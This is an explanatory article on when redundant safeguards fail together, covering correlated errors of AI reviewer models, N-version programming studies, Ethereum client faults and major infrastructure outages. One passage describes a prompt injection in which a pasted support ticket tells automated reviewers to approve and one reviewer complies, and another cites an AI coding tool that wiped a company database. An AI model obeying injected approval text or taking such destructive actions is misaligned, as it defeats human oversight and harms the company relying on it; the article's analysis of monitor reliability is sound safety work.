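# Independence of redundant reviewers, data paths and models: how backups fail together and how to show that they do not

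## What a second check is worth and what it assumes

Redundancy, in engineering, means having more than one part able to do the same protective job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. Aircraft carry duplicate hydraulic lines, and a hospital may have a second nurse check a dose before anyone gives it. Whoever adds the second part assumes that the fault that disables the first will leave the second working, though people rarely write this assumption down. It is called independence, and two parts are independent if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. Independence is a claim about failures, but people tend to infer it from other facts, such as the parts having different makers or sitting in different buildings.

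### An agent, two reviewers and a stop button

Suppose a company lets an AI agent propose changes to its live customer database. Before any change runs, two reviewer models from different companies must both approve it. Each reviewer reads its own monitoring feed, a stream of measurements that shows which tables are in use and how the database is behaving. An engineer at a separate console can stop a change at any point. Each reviewer, each feed and the console is a channel, the general term for a redundant part.

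*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the AI coding tool Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) describes a common safeguard in which fixed rules look for dangerous patterns in an agent's proposed action, one or more language models then give a verdict on it, and a person sometimes makes the final decision. A language model used this way is called a model judge.

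A demand is an occasion on which the protection is needed. Here, a demand occurs when the agent proposes something harmful, such as deleting a table of live orders that it has mistaken for test data. A reviewer that approves the deletion has missed. Counting misses requires a reference answer, which is the verdict the people counting treat as correct. The joint failure rate is the share of demands on which all the channels miss.

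### Ten layers

The case for stacking checks is that if their failures are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred with ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If harm requires all ten to fail at once and their failures are independent, its probability is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than with the single technique.

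If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten layers fail together, with probability 0.1. Nine of them then add no protection, and the stack is ten times as likely to fail as the single technique it replaced.

Designers use the same arithmetic to justify gates on AI agents. In Yang's collection of labelled agent actions, a layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions that should have been blocked, and one model judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 1.4% of those actions would get past both. Two judges that each miss 10.5% would both miss the same action 1.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but Yang found that they did so 5.2% of the time.

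### Two channels, exactly

With two reviewers, there is an exact formula for everything between those extremes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of harmful changes that reviewers A and B miss. Each reviewer has a column of data, with a 1 for every harmful change it misses and a 0 for every one it catches. The error correlation r is the Pearson correlation between the two columns. It is 0 exactly when the reviewers' misses are independent (this holds for variables with only two values, but not in general), and it rises as more of the misses fall on the same changes.

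The covariance of the two columns is the joint failure rate minus p₁p₂. The standard deviation of a column of ones and zeros is √(p(1−p)). Since correlation is covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, rearranging gives:

joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + r √(p₁(1−p₁)) √(p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this algebra to two language models that accept the same false claim, but the same algebra would also work for other redundant components, such as two pumps.

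The error rates by themselves also limit the joint rate, whatever the correlation. These are the Fréchet limits, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint failure rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The share of errors that both reviewers miss cannot exceed the share that the better reviewer misses, which sets the upper limit. The lower limit is zero unless their miss rates add up to more than 100%, in which case some of their misses must overlap. For example, if two reviewers each miss 60% of errors, at least 20% of errors get past both.

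Gorbett and colleagues work the case of error rates of 10% and 5%. Let A be the reviewer that misses 10% and B the one that misses 5%. Under independence they jointly miss 0.5%, and the upper limit is 5%, a tenfold range with neither reviewer getting any better or worse. Putting values of r into the formula fills in the range:

| Error correlation r | Both reviewers miss | Share of B's misses that A catches |
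|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than doubles the joint failure rate here. The table stops at 0.69 because channels with different error rates cannot reach a correlation of 1. A misses twice as often as B, so at least half of A's misses must fall on changes that B caught. At 0.69, A catches nothing that B misses, but a reader who assumes the maximum is 1 will think that some independence remains. For this reason, Gorbett and colleagues also report correlation as a fraction of the highest value that the error rates allow.

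Lowering the correlation between two reviewers' errors doesn't help if one reviewer's error rate rises too much as a result. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.1, and the company replaces A with a reviewer whose misses are independent of B's but who misses 30% of harmful changes. The share of harmful changes that both reviewers miss rises from 1.2% to 1.5%. Gorbett and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem in their data, where pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation but barely changed the rate of shared errors.

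Correlation measures the overlap without explaining it. An engineer with a particular mechanism in mind may prefer a different formula, which Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, applies to the protection systems of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN:

joint failure rate ≈ q + (1 − q) p₁p₂

Here q is the probability that a shared cause (a single fault, input or condition that can make several channels fail) defeats both channels at once, and p₁ and p₂ now cover only the failures that happen without it. If the shared cause defeats both channels on 1% of demands, and A and B otherwise fail at rates of 10% and 5%, the joint failure rate is 1.5% instead of the 0.5% expected under independence. If both reviewers then become ten times better, the joint rate falls only to 1.0%, whereas under independence it would fall a hundredfold, to 0.005%. Further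 improvement to the reviewers cannot bring the joint rate below the 1% due to the shared cause.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several channels fail together because of a shared cause. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), however, calls this a common cause failure in its safety and security glossary, and reserves "common mode" for cases in which the channels also fail in the same way.

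Three or more channels are harder to assess because even a full set of pairwise correlations doesn't determine how often all of them miss together, as Li (2026) proves in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. For example, if reviewers A and B each miss on the toss of a separate fair coin, and a third reviewer, C, misses exactly when A and B both miss or both succeed, then any two of the three are independent. But all three miss together on a quarter of demands, while multiplying their miss rates gives an eighth. If C instead misses exactly when A and B differ, the pairwise correlations are still zero, but the three never all miss together.

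### Who may block

In the example, both reviewers must approve a change, so a harmful one gets through only if A and B both miss it. The same reasoning applies to a person working with a model. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a researcher who spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70%, and argues that even a modest assistant helps a good deal if the two make different mistakes. If their misses are independent, the pair misses 6% of hazards (20% × 30%). In the worst case, the Fréchet limit, the pair misses 20%, because the assistant catches nothing that the researcher misses.

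A company could combine the votes in other ways, and the choice changes which failures do the damage. Take three reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful changes and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones:

| Rule | Harmful changes that pass, independent errors | Harmful changes that pass, fully correlated errors | Harmless changes blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may block (all must approve) | 0.1% | 10% | 14% |
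| Majority decides | 2.8% | 10% | 0.7% |
| One approval is enough | 27% | 10% | about 0.01% |

Whether correlated errors raise or lower the risk depends on the voting rule. They raise it under the top two rules and lower it under the bottom one. For the two extreme rules, Li proves in general that positive correlation raises the risk when harm requires every channel to fail and lowers it when any single failure is enough.

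If two of three reviewers fail from a shared cause, a majority vote lets them overrule the third even when it is right, whereas under a veto the third reviewer would have stopped the change. Majority voting does produce fewer false alarms than vetoes. Yang points out that when vetoes are stacked, harm gets through only if every layer misses it, but any single layer can raise a false alarm. With three vetoes, one harmless change in seven is blocked. Sakharov warns that frequent unnecessary interventions can hide genuine faults, so false alarms affect safety as well as convenience.

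### Different, separate, independent

Diversity is a difference between channels in design, maker, data or method. The IAEA glossary includes independence in its definition, which is two or more independent systems with different attributes, such as working principles, design teams or manufacturers, that reduce the possibility of common cause failure. That may suit a glossary, but it makes it easy for a buyer to see two manufacturers' names and assume the systems are independent. Sakharov separates the two ideas and treats diversity as something that can support independence, but only where this has been shown for each way the channels might fail.

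The two reviewer models are diverse in that they come from different companies, but they may still miss the same harmful changes. Separately built programs fail on the same inputs more often than expected by chance.

Physically separating the two monitoring feeds by putting them in different cities protects against a fire in either city, but not against errors in a source that both feeds copy. Sakharov notes that monitoring systems at the Large Hadron Collider that watch quite different physical quantities may all rely on the same equipment to dump the beam.

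Conversely, identical parts can be independent. Two disk drives of the same model will usually wear out on different days, but a bug in their shared firmware can stop both in the same hour. They are independent with respect to wear but not with respect to the bug. Sakharov generalizes this into a rule that a component is independent only relative to the other barriers and to a particular failure scenario.

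### Independent, trusted, in time

A second channel protects against the failure of the first only if it does not fail for the same reason, people can trust its verdict, and it acts soon enough. Any one of these conditions can fail even when the other two are met.

In the example, the two feeds run on separate servers, but they are not independent if both take their readings from one collector program. If that collector stalls overnight, both feeds show the orders table as idle, and both reviewers approve the deletion, each reasoning correctly from what its feed shows.

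To illustrate trust, suppose the agent's change request includes text pasted from a customer's support ticket, and that text contains an instruction for automated reviewers to approve. Reviewer B complies. Yang notes that an attacker who controls the text of an action can target the judges through it. Reviewer A may still catch the change, but the company is now relying on a single reviewer without knowing it.

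The engineer can help only if there is enough time to act. Sakharov adds up the time to detect a problem, evaluate it, send the signal, operate the stopping mechanism and bring the system to a safe state, and requires the total to be shorter than the time in which the damage can still be prevented. Suppose the alert takes five seconds to appear, the engineer needs twenty to understand it and the stop command takes another five. That is thirty seconds, compared with the nine that Mallett reported. The table would be lost even if the engineer's judgement were excellent and entirely independent of both models. Sakharov concludes that where no active response could be fast enough, protection has to be passive, so that it works without anything having to detect a problem or decide what to do. A database that keeps deleted rows for a day would be a rough equivalent.

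### What a design document leaves open

A design diagram can refute independence by showing that both feeds depend on one collector. The absence of a shared collector does not establish independence, because independence depends on which demands the channels fail on, and a diagram does not show that. Separate test scores for the reviewers do not help much either. If reviewer A fails on 10% of demands and reviewer B on 5%, they could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 5%. Testing independence requires comparing both reviewers' verdicts on the same demands. Gorbett and colleagues write that the assumption that a checker and the model it checks fail differently is "almost never tested".

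A backup can also break without anyone noticing, and the IAEA glossary notes that the failure may not show until the backup is tested or needed. If last Tuesday's update made Reviewer B approve everything, its record would still look perfect after a week of harmless changes. Tests can reveal such failures, but only in the parts they cover. Sakharov points out that testing a sensor or the decision logic doesn't prove that the final protective action works. For example, a drill in which the engineer presses stop and a light turns red shows that the light works, but not that the stop takes effect.

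Over time, systems also stop matching their documents. In *When Redundancy Actually Helps*, Marc Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, asks whether the backup can carry the load once it takes over, what stops cost-cutting from removing the spare capacity, and how anyone keeps testing that the switchover works. Brooker thinks that answering these questions typically takes at least as much investment as building the redundancy did, and that even deliberate failure drills usually cannot test the biggest failures continuously. Brooker adds that the added complexity must not reduce availability by more than the redundancy increases it. The background to these concerns is a 2011 disruption of Amazon's block storage service, which took more than two days to recover from fully. Looking back on it, a colleague recalled that a second network had seemed a way to improve availability, and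 concluded that only some forms of redundancy do.

The remaining evidence is production evidence, meaning records and tests from the system in real use. For the two reviewers, it would include a log of real harmful proposals with both verdicts on each. Such a log fills slowly, because a well-run database may take years to receive two hundred harmful proposals. At a joint failure rate of 0.5%, the company should expect only one joint miss among those two hundred.

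## Why separately built programs fail on the same inputs

Software is well suited to testing whether things built separately fail independently, because a researcher can have dozens of people write the same program and run every version on identical inputs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and a voting routine takes the majority's output. Copies of a single program would all contain the same mistakes, so engineers use separate teams in the hope that their mistakes will differ.

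If the versions failed independently, their failure rates would multiply, as with stacked layers of checks. Three cheaply tested versions could then reach a reliability that is very costly to demonstrate for a single program, as Salako and Strigini (2013) point out in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1985) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven graduate and senior undergraduate students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same six-page specification. The program had to examine up to 100 radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students tested their own programs, and each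 program then had to pass a check on 200 typical inputs. Each program got a different set of inputs so that the check would not filter out shared faults. All 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs that followed Boeing's idea of realistic use.

The programs were individually reliable, as Knight and Leveson reported in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Six of the 27 never failed, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9%. A majority vote among three versions fails whenever at least two of them fail. There are three possible pairs, so if failures were independent, the failure rate would be at most about 3 × 0.0007², or 1.5 inputs in a million. The actual average for groups of three was 40 in a million, some 25 times as high, and the statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Voting still cut the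 failure rate to about a seventeenth of the average version's.

Some of the joint failures happened because programmers made the same mistake. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, counts eight faults that recurred in similar form, the most widespread of them in four of the 27 programs. Other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. Knight and Leveson concluded that these faults were connected by what the programs had to compute for a given input. Training at a single university can't explain the correlated failures either, since all of them involved programs from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had faults that coincided with those of a student who had none.

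Bishop describes one way that programs with unrelated faults can fail together. Suppose a program raises an alarm if any of several conditions is true, and a fault makes it miscalculate one of them. The error matters only when all the other conditions are false, because otherwise the alarm goes off anyway. Let P₀ be the share of inputs on which they are all false, and suppose two programs make their internal errors independently, with probabilities a and b. They then fail visibly on aP₀ and bP₀ of inputs, and fail together on abP₀. If these visible failures were independent, the programs would fail together on only abP₀² of inputs, so the actual rate is 1/P₀ times that. If P₀ is 5%, they fail together 20 times as often as they would if the failures were independent, however rare the internal errors are.

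The missile program is full of conditions joined in this way. Bishop estimates that they could raise joint failures by a factor of 10 or 100, and thinks the program may be something of a worst case. So the experiment refutes independence as a general assumption, but its factor of 25 may not apply to other programs.

### The argument over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students attacked the experiment for years. They attributed the result to a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied that the rival experiments had also used students. The programs in their experiment also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, though one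 of those UCLA experiments may have used deliberately difficult inputs.

The critics also thought that 200 acceptance inputs were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that acceptance testing was meant only to ensure that the programs were fit for the experiment, and that more testing might not have helped. A later study by Shimeall and Leveson, with eight versions of a program, found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. A plausible reason is that testers overlook the same cases as programmers.

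Avizienis and Michael Lyu pointed to a UCLA flight-control experiment in six programming languages, where the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Counting identical faults doesn't show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can cause failures on the same input, and Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification dictated algorithms and data structures, which left the teams little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later ran the statistical test on 20 programs from four universities and again found that the programs did not fail independently.

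Another objection concerned what to count as a failure. If two of three versions give different wrong answers, no wrong answer gets a majority, and Mark Joseph, another of Avizienis's former students, argued that the system has then not produced a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer when one is needed has failed. Who is right depends on the system. A flight computer has to keep flying the aircraft, whereas a database can safely refuse a change when its reviewers disagree. Joseph's argument doesn't help the two reviewers in the running example, though, because a reviewer can miss a harmful change only by approving it, so if both miss it, they always agree.

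Nobody knew how professional programmers would have done. Knight and Leveson suspected that students' mistakes would be more random than professionals', and so less likely to coincide, but neither side had data. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for this one program, and that nobody had shown that N-version programming reaches the failure rate usually required of critical aircraft systems, one per billion flight hours.

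### Hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that explains why even perfectly isolated teams should expect joint failures. In Salako and Strigini's description of the model, developing a program is like drawing one at random from all the programs that a team might have written. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. The difficulty of input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x.

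Now two teams work in the same way but in complete isolation. For any particular input x, the failures of their programs are independent, and both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of θ(x)² over all the inputs that arise in use. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

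The first term is what independence predicts. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. On average, then, two such programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts, and in practice more often. (A particular pair may do better or worse than the average. Some pairs share no failures at all.)

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs would fail on any given hard input, and that no program ever fails on the rest. A program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. But every failure falls within the hard 1%, where two separately built programs both fail a quarter of the time. They therefore fail together on 0.25% of all inputs, a hundred times the independent figure. The error correlation in the two-channel formula is about 0.5.

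Bishop's hidden errors are a special case of this model, in which difficulty is concentrated on the inputs that let an error through. Under the model, keeping the teams apart isn't enough to make their programs fail independently. If programmers have read the same textbooks and have the same blind spots, θ is high wherever those blind spots matter, even if the programmers never meet. The algebra isn't specific to programs, and a later section looks at how far the same questions are hard for language models from different companies.

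In this example, majority voting among three programs performs worse than a two-program system that fails only when both programs fail. On an input that half of all programs get wrong, a majority of three also gets it wrong half the time, so voting is no more reliable than a single program. If more than half would get it wrong, voting is more likely to fail than a single program.

### Different methods, different hard inputs

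Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in 1989 and gave each team its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. The same steps then lead to:

joint failure rate = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If, for every input, at least one of the two methods always produces a program that handles it correctly, the programs never fail together, even though each is faulty.

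To see how different the methods have to be, let each team again fail half the time on 1% of inputs, but let only some of the hard inputs be the same for both:

| Hard inputs that both teams share | Both programs fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 100 times |
| Half | 0.125% | 50 times |
| One in ten | 0.025% | 10 times |
| One in a hundred | 0.0025% | the same |
| None | 0% | better |

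Two programs will fail together less often than independent ones only if the inputs that are hard for one are almost entirely different from those that are hard for the other, which no manager could count on. Even a modest separation helps, since halving the overlap halves the joint failures. Salako and Strigini warn that two development processes will always differ in some respect, and that this alone is no reason to expect an especially low joint failure rate. The differences have to affect which inputs are hard. Using different programming languages seems not to do this, since Bishop found little relation between the language and the number of common faults.

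Faults in separately built programs can be negatively correlated. Bishop reports on a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. In a follow-up, researchers switched on the original faults one at a time and measured how often each pair coincided. Some pairs coincided far more often than independence predicts and others far less. In the strongly negative pairs, one program's fault could only turn a 0 into a 1 and the other's could only turn a 1 into a 0, so at least one of the two outputs was always right.

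Strict isolation between teams also has a drawback. If a specification is ambiguous, sending every team a correction removes a likely cause of common faults, but it may also spread one person's view of how to solve the problem. Salako and Strigini describe a trade-off in which a little communication can improve each version enough that the system fails less often overall, even if the remaining failures coincide more. Boeing decided against diverse application software for the 777 on the related grounds that isolating the teams would have impeded communication within the project.

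### How much voting gained

Several groups measured the benefit of taking a majority of three versions:

| Experiment | Average version fails | Majority of three fails | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile interceptor, 27 versions | 0.07% | 0.004% | about 17 times |
| UCLA, three specifications, 18 versions | 27% | 20% | 1.4 times |
| NASA, 20 versions, from Knight and Leveson | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 times |
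| NASA, 20 versions, from Bishop | not given | not given | 4 times |
| University of Iowa and Rockwell, 12 versions, from Bishop | not given | not given | 13 times |

The two figures for the NASA programs are hard to reconcile. Bishop's is probably the safer one to use, because it is later and is based on what Bishop calls a statistically unbiased estimate. The Iowa and Rockwell figure rises to about 58 if the voting routine also repairs the state of outvoted versions.

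Results vary widely around these averages. Depending on the operating mode, between 60% and 80% of the possible NASA triples masked every failure, while one in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less. A company that builds a real system gets one triple and cannot tell in advance how well it will mask failures.

The Iowa and Rockwell programs did well mainly because they contained few faults. Bishop calculates that if each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, the chance that at least two of three are fault-free is also 50%, so voting gains nothing unless the faults happen to differ. If each version has a 90% chance, the risk of a faulty majority is about a third of the risk that a single program is faulty, and at 99% it is about a thirtieth. Voting therefore helps most when developers already write good software, and Bishop concludes that it cannot replace careful quality control.

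Ordinary testing also removes some kinds of fault better than others. In a German experiment with reactor software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults remained, including 10 from the specification. Testing had removed nearly all the faults that programmers introduced on their own, but hardly any that came from the specification they shared. A team could follow that specification perfectly and still build the wrong thing. Bishop therefore suggests that it may make more sense to introduce diversity at a higher level, using protective systems that work in different ways, than to write several programs that meet the same requirements.

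### Ethereum's several clients

Ethereum, a public blockchain, relies on separately written programs. Each participating computer runs an execution client, which checks transactions, and a consensus client, which votes on the next block. Several teams write separate versions of each client to common specifications. A block becomes final once validators (the participants with a vote) holding about two-thirds of the voting weight have backed it. A fault that stops validators with less than a third of the weight from voting therefore cannot stop blocks from becoming final, but a fault that leads validators with two-thirds of the weight to back an invalid block can make that block final.

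The worse of these happened on Holesky, a test network, on 24 February 2025, shortly after the Pectra upgrade. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, accepted an invalid block, and that a supermajority of the network was running one of the three. EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025) notes that two others, Erigon and Reth, worked correctly. Consensus clients follow the chain with the most votes, which in this case was the invalid one, so even operators whose own software worked correctly were stuck on it.

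All three clients had the wrong address for the deposit contract, the account into which validators pay their stakes. According to Beiko and Havel (2025), in *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem*, some clients used the address from Ethereum's main network, while others had no setting for Holesky and defaulted to a string of zeros. Both errors led clients to accept the same bad block, just as different faults had produced coincident failures in the missile programs. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* traces the omission to the specification, which gave only the main network's address. No block became final for two weeks. Afterwards, so many validators were waiting to leave that the queue would have taken about a year and a half to clear, and developers moved their testing to a new network.

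Developers responded by adding a standard query that makes each client report its settings. The Ethereum Foundation's *Testing eth_config* (2025) describes how testers can compare every client's answer with a configuration file known to be correct, or compare the clients with each other and flag any that differs from the majority. Comparing the clients with each other would have exposed the disagreement on Holesky, though it might have flagged clients that were configured correctly. It would find nothing if every client had copied the same wrong address, but the check against a known file could still catch that error.

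The main network has had smaller failures. In May 2023, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*, the consensus clients Prysm and Teku both used too much computing power on old, mostly worthless votes, while a third client, Lighthouse, discarded them and kept working. At one point participation fell to 30.7%. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* reports that finality was delayed by four epochs on one day and nine on the next, or about 26 and 58 minutes. Prysm ran on 37.6% of validating nodes, which was enough to halt finality even if Teku had kept working.

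Old votes made Prysm fail again on 4 December 2025, just after another upgrade, but this time client diversity contained the fault. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) reports that nearly all Prysm nodes went offline and that the network at times missed more than 30% of its blocks but never stopped finalizing. According to *Post Fusaka issues summary*, participation fell from about 97% to about 77%, a drop roughly equal to Prysm's share of the network, and recovered within hours. The network kept finalizing because the other clients did not share the fault and Prysm no longer had more than a third of the vote.

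Separately written clients can also contain the same third-party code. Ethereum Foundation's *Triage is the product* (2026) describes a flaw that AI agents found in libp2p, the networking library used by Ethereum's consensus clients. The flaw let an outsider crash a node remotely. OSV's *CVE-2026-34219* (2026) lists the flaw in the library's Rust package, so an attacker could have used it only against clients that used that package.

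## How backup data paths, sources and interfaces come to share a fault

Two programs that share no code can still fail together if something outside them connects them. The same bad input may reach both, or the equipment that switches between them may break. Descriptions of the individual programs often omit these connections, and engineers have discovered several only during large outages.

### The same input to identical systems

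On 28 August 2023, one flight plan stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the UK and disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 passengers. NATS, the company that runs most of the country's air traffic control, had a main system and a backup, and both stopped within 20 seconds of receiving the plan. The UK Civil Aviation Authority commissioned an independent review, and the final report was published in 2024.

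The plan was a valid one for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. NATS received both the route as filed and an expanded version from the European agency Eurocontrol, which included extra waypoints (named positions along the route). The software used the expanded version to find the waypoints where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It then looked for those waypoints in the filed route to extract the UK part.

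The filed route did not list the UK exit point, so the software tried later waypoints from the expanded version. One was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The software found DVL in the filed route too, but there it stood for Devils Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away and much earlier in the journey. The flight appeared to leave the UK before entering it. The software had no rule for this, so it shut down to avoid giving controllers wrong data. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and shut down as well.

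A backup of this kind protects against a broken disk or a power failure in the main system, but not against a bad input. This also follows from Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. If both channels run the same program, and it always treats a given input the same way, the difficulty θ of each input is either 0 or 1. The joint failure rate, which is the average of θ², then equals the average of θ, which is the failure rate of one copy. The software had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, which showed that such inputs were rare but was no evidence that the backup would survive one.

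NATS could have guarded against this with a separately written backup, though a second team might also have overlooked duplicate waypoint names. A cheaper protection is to have the program set aside any flight plan it can't interpret and process the rest. Shutting down kept wrong data from controllers, but one unreadable plan then stopped the processing of all the others.

Two different reviewers can share a fault if one program prepares their input. In the running example, suppose a formatting program cuts off the end of long change requests before sending them to the two reviewer models, and the command that deletes the orders table is at the end of a long request. Both models then approve the harmless-looking part they receive. Choosing models from different companies doesn't help, because neither model receives the command.

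### When the redundancy itself causes the failure

Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. The outage began in a system that AWS had made redundant for reliability. AWS described the sequence in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of machines. The machines behind DynamoDB change all the time, so a program called the DNS Planner keeps writing new lists of addresses, called plans. Another program, the DNS Enactor, applies each plan. AWS ran three copies of the Enactor in separate groups of data centers so updates would continue if one copy failed.

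Two of the Enactors then interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor applied one of these to every address quickly, and then started a routine that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check from the start was out of date by then, so nothing stopped it.
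4. The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use.

DynamoDB's regional name now resolved to no addresses, so programs could not open new connections to the database. The deletion also left the records in a state that none of the Enactors could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. DynamoDB was unreachable for almost three hours, and some dependent services had problems well into the afternoon. AWS switched off the automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition.

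Neither Enactor had broken down. Their clean-up and updating routines were each reasonable, but together they were unsafe when one Enactor ran much slower than another. A single Enactor working through its plans in order could not have produced this sequence. Running the Enactors in separate data centers didn't prevent it, because they all had to write to the same record.

The earlier formula for a shared cause also shows how reliable such machinery has to be. Let c be the probability that the coordinating machinery defeats both channels, and p the rate at which each channel otherwise fails. The pair does better than a single channel only if c + (1 − c)p² is less than p, which means:

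c < p / (1 + p)

If one channel fails on 1% of demands, adding a second improves reliability only if the coordinating machinery fails on less than about 0.99%. If one channel fails on 0.01%, the limit is just under 0.01%. The coordinating machinery therefore has to be more reliable than a single channel, which is harder to achieve when that channel is already very reliable. Brooker's condition that complexity must not reduce availability by more than redundancy increases it is the same requirement.

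### Separate lines on one network

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November 2026, the longest such stop since September 2001. The FAA counted more than 12,000 cancelled flights that day, according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026). About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

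Controllers talk to pilots by radio and follow aircraft by radar, but a single telecommunications network carries much of the traffic from both between FAA facilities. The network connects more than 4,400 facilities and manages more than 29,000 services, according to *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)* by L3Harris, the contractor that runs it.

The trouble started at a radio communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was replacing copper lines with optical fiber. WNYC's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford's testimony to Congress on 1 December. A technician tried and failed to install a new communications device on 21 October. On a second attempt, on 13 November, the device still did not configure properly because the primary fiber line had a fault that the technician didn't know about. The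 technician forced the change through. This set off what Bedford called "a cascading event on a backup copper line", and a flood of signals spread across the network.

The flood reached about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds and overwhelmed older equipment. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude flights reported intermittent radar and communications signals, at times on both their primary and backup lines, according to Newsday's *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Scribner reports that investigators traced the traffic to El Dorado and possibly to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. The network stabilized once L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites.

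These accounts concern lines and network equipment and do not establish that the backup radios failed. Scribner notes that air traffic centers have backup transmitters and receivers, and that switching to them in an ordinary radio failure seldom takes more than a minute. But a controller can use a transmitter only if their voice can reach it, so if the main and backup radios depend on the same network, a network fault can make both unusable.

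Officials and companies have disagreed about what went wrong. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that the day after the outage, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a faulty router during routine maintenance. L3Harris (2026) later attributed the flood to an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change from copper to fiber, and asked the router's manufacturer to modify its software. *L3Harris Technologies* (Burke, 2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, whose subsidiary Juniper made the new device, replied that the device was not a router and had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. It also reports Bedford's statement that the outage exposed a "design flaw" that appeared only when three elements combined.

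Duffy gave the latest official account to the Senate on 2 December, saying that L3Harris had misconfigured the device, creating a loop of data, and had not monitored the network adequately. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) notes that this differs somewhat from Bedford's emphasis on the faulty fiber line. Both explanations may be partly right, since a device can be misconfigured because a line is faulty. The findings are still preliminary. Duffy's department has asked its Inspector General to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), and L3Harris says it will cooperate.

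The dispute matters for assigning blame and choosing a repair, but much less for judging the redundancy. Whichever component started the flood, traffic from one or two remote sites could disturb radar and voice, on main and backup lines, at centers across the country. In Bedford's account, the backup line even helped the fault spread. Main and backup paths must meet somewhere because they have to reach the same destination. Unless something limits the traffic where they meet, a fault on either path can overload what lies beyond that point.

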